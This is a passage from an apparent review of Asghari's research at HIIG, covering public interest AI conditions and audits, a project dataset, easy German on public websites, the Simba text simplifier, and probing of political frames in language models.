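Openness to validation depends on people being able to understand a decision. In 2022 HIIG published *What to explain when explaining is difficult*, a primer on explaining automated decisions. Züger's final report to the group's funder, *Abschlussbericht “Public Interest AI”*, lists 13 authors for the primer. Asghari's name comes first, but the order is alphabetical, so it doesn't show who led the work.

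The primer's subtitle refers to "meaningful information", the GDPR's phrase for what an organisation must tell people about the logic of certain automated decisions. *AI for the public* suggests one test of whether information is meaningful, which is whether it helps people check a system's outcomes against its justification. By that test, a list of the data a welfare system uses would be a poor explanation for someone who has lost a benefit, unless it helped them see whether the decision was wrong.

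The special issue, published in September 2024, has six research papers, three interviews and the two opinion pieces. Several contributions return to the problems of SyRI. The Dutch government had argued that it needed to withhold the system's logic to prevent manipulation. Margaret Warthon examines when officials may do this and proposes proportionality as the test. María Alejandra Nicolás and Rafael Cardoso Sampaio studied Brazil's social security institute, where automation made the service more efficient but led to automatic denials and created barriers for people with weak digital skills.

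Most of the papers deal with laws and policies for AI in general. Züger and Asghari's own research focuses more on projects designed to serve the public from the start, a difference they attribute in their introduction to the contributions they received. They also added a sixth condition, sustainability, which they had treated in 2022 as part of equality. The workshop proceedings that Asghari and Züger edited in 2025 continued the discussion with more technical papers.

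### The dataset of projects

The group began collecting existing projects with a questionnaire. HIIG's *Call for Participation* (2022) invited projects from around the world to fill it in and appear on an online map, and 34 did so, according to Züger's final report.

The group also compiled a larger dataset between 2022 and the end of 2024. In *Public Interest AI Projects Dataset*, Züger, Asghari and Lübbert (2025) explain that the group found projects through its professional contacts, its own research and a web search with a fixed set of terms. For the web search, the researchers went through the first 20 results and followed links up to two levels deep. To be included, a project had to fit Bozeman's definition of the public interest and not be driven by profit at its core.

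That is a much lower bar than the five conditions, so being in the dataset doesn't mean a project has met them. Each entry has 14 attributes, such as funding, location and the UN Sustainable Development Goals it relates to. Asghari helped work out what kind of AI the projects used, according to HIIG's *Artificial intelligence with purpose* (2025), though for many this was a best guess based on a website.

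Neither description gives the total number of projects or a statistical analysis, and the sample isn't representative. The researchers' general impression is that many of the projects are part of research efforts, and HIIG says that profit motives often clash with the common good. In their introduction to the special issue, Züger and Asghari add that many projects never get past the prototype stage, partly because public funding runs out after a few years and the market is then supposed to take over. They also found that developers often relied on a "gut feeling" that their work was useful and gave no explicit reason why it served the public, which would mean that many projects don't meet the first condition.

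*Can AI strengthen democracy*, a later HIIG dataset with a narrower subject, presents 98 AI projects that explicitly claim to serve democratic purposes. It is part of Züger's Impact AI project.

### From conditions to an audit

Others have used the conditions too. In 2023 HIIG reported that a Wikimedia study was drawing on the group's ideas to assess several of the German government's data projects.

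The most thorough attempt to apply them is an audit method that Züger, State and Winter (2026) present in *Impact Matters!*. Asghari was not a co-author. The method combines the original five conditions with sustainability, which is now a separate concept of equal weight. Auditors hold at least four interviews with a project's staff, using a guide with 218 questions, and can also talk to users and people the system affects. They then rate the project against a list of criteria.

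The method deals with the shortage of evidence better than with the question of who decides. Züger and colleagues say it can't verify that a project is in the public interest, and they offer no label or certificate. They want to make a project's choices visible so others can debate them. But an audit needs the consent of the project's owners, and a ministry as secretive as the one behind SyRI could refuse.

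## Technical studies of language and language models

Asghari's technical research in Berlin was mostly about language. Part of it addressed the problem that many people in Germany can't understand the information public bodies publish online.

### Easy German on the web

*Leichte Sprache* ("easy language") is a set of formal rules for writing German that people with cognitive disabilities can understand. It has existed since the early 2000s, and new laws have made it more important. A 2016 EU directive requires public sector websites to be accessible to people with disabilities, and one of its four principles is that the content must be understandable. Hewett and Asghari explain in HIIG's *Lowering the barriers* (2023) that most EU countries implemented the directive with one or two laws, while Germany passed 54. In about two thirds of German states, state and municipal websites must give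 the gist of their content in Leichte Sprache. Six states refer to a different standard.

Asghari, Hewett and Züger (2023), in *On the Prevalence of Leichte Sprache on the German Web*, investigated how much of it these laws had produced. They trained a neural network to tell easy German from standard German and ran it on pages from a large public archive of the web. The code that Asghari, Hewett and Züger published with the study shows that they kept only .de sites listed in Curlie, a web directory that groups sites by subject. Government and science sites had the lowest share of easy pages, and sites for children, games and news had the highest. (An easy page isn't necessarily in Leichte Sprache, since a children's site can use short sentences without following the rules.)

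They also collected a list of public sector websites from several states and searched them for Leichte Sprache itself. They found 2,413 such pages, but only a third of the sites had any, and only 40 had more than three. The quality was generally high, probably because specialist agencies write most of these texts and often have them checked by people who need Leichte Sprache.

The shortage is probably due in large part to incentives, like the problems Asghari studied at Delft. The law sets no minimum amount, and the offices that monitor compliance told the researchers that they check only whether a site has one page in Leichte Sprache, so a town that has published one page has little legal reason to pay for a second.

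Asghari and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of public sector websites are still not accessible in this respect. A third of them have some accessible content, but it is typically only a page or two covering navigation and key facts. Hewett and Asghari recommend that all monitoring offices publish the list of sites they are responsible for, so that readers can tell public bodies which content they need most. Demand seems uneven, based on the few usage figures the researchers received. Berlin's waste collection and public transport services, for example, reported fairly high numbers of page views.

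*Auditing the Text Understandability of German Public Administration Websites* covers more than 49,900 websites from 26 large German counties and reports that the vast majority of the text is difficult or very difficult to understand. As a result, people who find no Leichte Sprache version often can't use the ordinary page instead.

### Predicting difficulty and simplifying text

A year before the Leichte Sprache study, Asghari and Hewett entered a competition to predict how difficult a German sentence is for people learning the language. Learners had rated sentences from 41 Wikipedia articles on a scale from 1 to 7, with 7 the most complex. The teams received 1,000 rated sentences for training and had to predict the average rating of each of 210 others.

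In *HIIG at GermEval 2022*, Asghari and Hewett (2022) describe a system that averages two predictions. One comes from XLM-R, a language model pretrained on text in 100 languages, which they trained further on the rated sentences. The other comes from a linear regression on 34 features, the most important being words per sentence, syllables per sentence and characters per word. Compared with XLM-R, the regression gave higher scores to long sentences, many of them just lists, and lower scores to short sentences with uncommon words.

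A weighted average of the two models did slightly better than XLM-R alone because their errors differed. Its error was 0.446 points, compared with 0.458 for XLM-R and 0.541 for the regression. The competition used an adjusted root mean square error, which is roughly the typical distance from the learners' rating, with large misses counting extra.

Asghari and Hewett added 86,613 sentences with artificial scores, taken from reference works for adults and children, but this made the predictions worse. They suspect that the scores were too noisy, or that children and language learners find different things difficult. The learners' own ratings are also somewhat subjective. They gave "Seawater is slightly alkaline" a 1, although beginners are unlikely to know the word "alkaline".

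Simba, which HIIG released in September 2024, rewrites difficult text. According to HIIG's *Simba* (2024), it shortens sentences, replaces long words with shorter ones and adds information to make connections clearer. In the same year, Hewett, Asghari and Manfred Stede wrote *Elaborative Simplification for German-Language Texts*, a paper on adding such explanations.

The tool uses Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a large language model from Meta, which the team trained further on German newspaper articles. According to HIIG's *SIMBA text assistant*, an earlier version used a model from Mistral and articles that professional translators had simplified to levels A2 and B1 (roughly elementary and lower intermediate). Text at those levels is easier to read but doesn't necessarily follow the rules of Leichte Sprache.

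Simba is mainly Hewett's work. She started the project and trained the model, and HIIG credits Asghari and Christopher Richter with support on the technical implementation. Asghari's role is slightly larger in the project's documentation, which lists all three as responsible for the technical side.

Like other language models, Simba sometimes gets facts wrong, and Hewett advises users to compare its output carefully with the original. This is hard for people who need Simba because the original is too difficult. The browser extension also reads only the first 2,600 words of a page, according to HIIG's instructions.

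In HIIG's *From theory to practice and back again* (2024), Hewett assesses Simba against the group's own conditions for public interest AI. Simba's purpose is easy to justify, since about 12% of German-speaking adults in Germany can read and write no more than simple sentences. But Llama-3's training data is poorly documented, and future users had only a small part in the design. The team consulted researchers with experience of disability and discrimination, exchanged ideas with some organisations and potential users, and did the evaluation in-house.

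Hewett argues that more participation would have been difficult for a small team, and that the requirement should depend on a project's size. This is understandable, but it relaxes a condition that Züger and Asghari introduced because developers can't determine the public interest alone. In the final report to the funder, Züger concedes that the group could have evaluated Simba more intensively with partners. Simba also shows little sign of wide use so far. Firefox's undated listing for HIIG's *Simba Text Assistant* shows 15 users and no reviews, though this excludes the web app and other browsers.

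### Political frames in language models

On the day HIIG released Simba, Asghari and Nenno gave a presentation in Vilnius on their study of political frames. Following the linguist George Lakoff, they define a frame as a mental structure that shapes how people see the world. For example, a defendant in a political trial might call it a "witch hunt", which makes people think about unfairness, while the prosecution talks about the "rule of law", which makes them think about equality before the law.

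The study focuses on two frames from Lakoff's work on politics. In the "strict father" frame, a strong authority keeps order through discipline. In the "nurturing parent" frame, the authority protects and guides people and responds to misbehaviour with empathy. Lakoff argues that people think of the nation as a family, so their ideas about good parenting influence their political views.

Asghari and Nenno wanted to know whether language models can write and recognise texts that evoke such frames, and which parts of a model hold information about a frame. They chose ten frames, including "us vs. them" and "mastery over nature", and gave five models only the frames' names. For each frame, the models had to write a short story, pick a passage from the Bible and describe a science fiction plot. Two people judged whether each of the 270 texts evoked the right frame. They agreed 88% of the time,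 and a third person settled the rest.

About 90% of GPT-4's texts evoked the requested frame, compared with 78% for Mistral-7B, 72% for Llama-2-7B, 65% for Yi-6B and 55% for Vicuna-7B. Vicuna's score would be 63% without its eight invalid outputs, such as refusals and blank answers.

The models evoked the frame in 79 of 90 stories of their own, but in only 110 of 180 passages and plots from existing works. About a third of those 110 also contained invented details. Mistral-7B, for example, described an artificial intelligence called Cheradenine Moraldei in Iain M. Banks's novel *Use of Weapons*, which has no such character, though the story still evoked the strict father frame.

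Some failures may be due to the frames' names. The worst result, 37%, was for the frame "information follows individual dispositions", which Asghari and Nenno later thought they should have called "confirmation bias".

For the recognition test, the researchers first asked a model to name the frames in a text. The answers were hard to score because a story can evoke several frames at once. A father who checks his child's homework, for example, could fit both parenting frames. So they instead asked three Llama models what percentage of a text evoked each parenting frame, and counted 80% or more as a yes. They had removed giveaway words such as "strict" and "nurturing" from the texts.

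| Texts counted as a yes | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict father texts, for strict father | 11 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Nurturing parent texts, for nurturing parent | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Strict father texts, for nurturing parent | 13 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Nurturing parent texts, for strict father | 13 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Other texts, for strict father | 31% | 8% | 14% |
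| Other texts, for nurturing parent | 62% | 3% | 15% |

Llama-3-70B detected every true case, and Asghari and Nenno consider its other positives reasonable because the frames overlap. Llama-2-7B returned far too many positives. Llama-3-8B rarely detected a parenting frame in the other texts, but it detected the nurturing parent frame in most of the strict father stories. This result matters for the next part of the study, which used Llama-3-8B.

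### Looking for the frames inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called its hidden representation. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers, or dimensions.

Asghari and Nenno first used causal tracing, a method that other researchers had developed to find where models store facts. It has three steps:

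1. Give the model a sentence to complete and save all its hidden representations. Here the sentence was "In the 'strict father' frame, misbehavior is met with", and the model continued with "punishment". For the nurturing parent, it continued with "empathy".
2. Run the sentence again with random noise in place of the frame's name. The model now produces nonsense.
3. Repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring one saved representation, for a single token at a single layer. If the right word becomes likely again, that representation carries the missing information.

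Restoring the representation worked at the last token of the frame's name in the early layers and at the last token of the prompt in the later ones. They had expected this from the earlier work on facts. The model seems to collect information about the frame at its name and then move it to the end of the prompt, where it predicts the next word. But they report only one sentence per frame, so it is unclear how general the pattern is.

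They then examined layer 17, one of the first layers where the information shows up at the end of the prompt. They gave the model whole texts and recorded the 4,096 numbers for the last token of each. They trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, on these numbers to separate strict father texts from control texts that evoked neither frame, and a second probe to do the same for nurturing parent texts. To keep the probes from memorising the texts, they removed the least useful dimensions step by step until five were left, and then only one.

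They measured the result with the F1 score, which combines two things. Precision is the share of texts the probe labels as framed that really are, and recall is the share of framed texts that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Probes using a single dimension had F1 scores on new texts of 0.81 for the strict father and 0.88 for the nurturing parent, where 1 is a perfect score. With five dimensions, the scores were 0.94 and 0.88. The best single dimension was number 133 for the strict father and 529 for the nurturing parent.

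It is striking that one number out of 4,096 can do this, but the evidence is thin. Half of the texts were framed, so a probe that called every text framed would already get an F1 score of 0.67. Asghari and Nenno had about 39 texts per group and held back 20% for testing, so each test used only about 16 texts. One more mistake would lower the accuracy by about six percentage points.

Asghari and Nenno warn that the probe may rely on shortcuts, such as detecting "authority" or "punishment" in the strict father texts and "care" in the others. Their word counts make this a serious possibility. "Father" appears in all the strict father texts and "discipline" appears 22 times, while "children" and "parent" are the most common words in the nurturing parent texts. The control texts were about other subjects, such as nature or the spread of information, so a dimension that responds to family words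 could separate the groups without representing a frame. A better test would separate strict father stories from nurturing parent stories, since both are about families.

GPT-4 wrote about 20 additional stories for the parenting frames. The probes may partly have learned to recognise its style, which would be another shortcut.

Asghari and Nenno reply that each word has many dimensions of its own, so finding one distinctive dimension suggests that the elements of a frame reinforce one another. That is possible, but the probe can't show it, or show that the model uses the dimension when it writes. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher would have to strengthen or weaken the dimension and see whether the frame in the output changes. Asghari and Nenno propose this as future work, perhaps as a way to remove undesirable frames from a discourse. Interpretability researchers now often make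 such changes, which they call steering, to combinations of many dimensions as well as single ones.

All the models in the study date from 2023 or early 2024, and the large gap between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-70B on the recognition test is a good reason not to apply the scores to current models. Asghari and Nenno also raise the concern that models could use frames to write persuasive misinformation. That concern has, if anything, become more pressing as models have improved.

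### Hate speech

In 2024 Asghari and Züger published a chapter on automated hate-speech detection, which HIIG lists as *Es gibt keinen Algorithmus gegen Hass* ("There is no algorithm against hate"). The subtitle is about the opportunities and limits of automation in the fight against racism and antisemitism. The wording suggests they see some use for automatic detection but don't think it can solve the problem.

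The chapter is in Adeoso, Berendsen and colleagues' *Code & Vorurteil*, an essay collection from the Bildungsstätte Anne Frank, a German centre for political education. The contributors disagree about whether AI can help against discrimination. Matthias J. Becker and Jan Fillies write about how to use it against antisemitic codes and the normalisation of hate speech, while Jürgen Geuter writes about why AI applications can't be allies. Judging by the titles, Asghari and Züger are somewhere between these positions.

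In their introduction, Adeoso and colleagues argue that many problems with AI are familiar social problems that people have to solve among themselves. They also point out that keeping hatred out of chatbots burdens poorly paid workers in the global South, who have to sort violent and hateful material out of the training data.

A hate-speech detector can rely on the same kind of shortcut as the frame probes. If it has learned to react to particular words, it will miss hatred expressed in coded language and may flag someone who quotes a slur to object to it.
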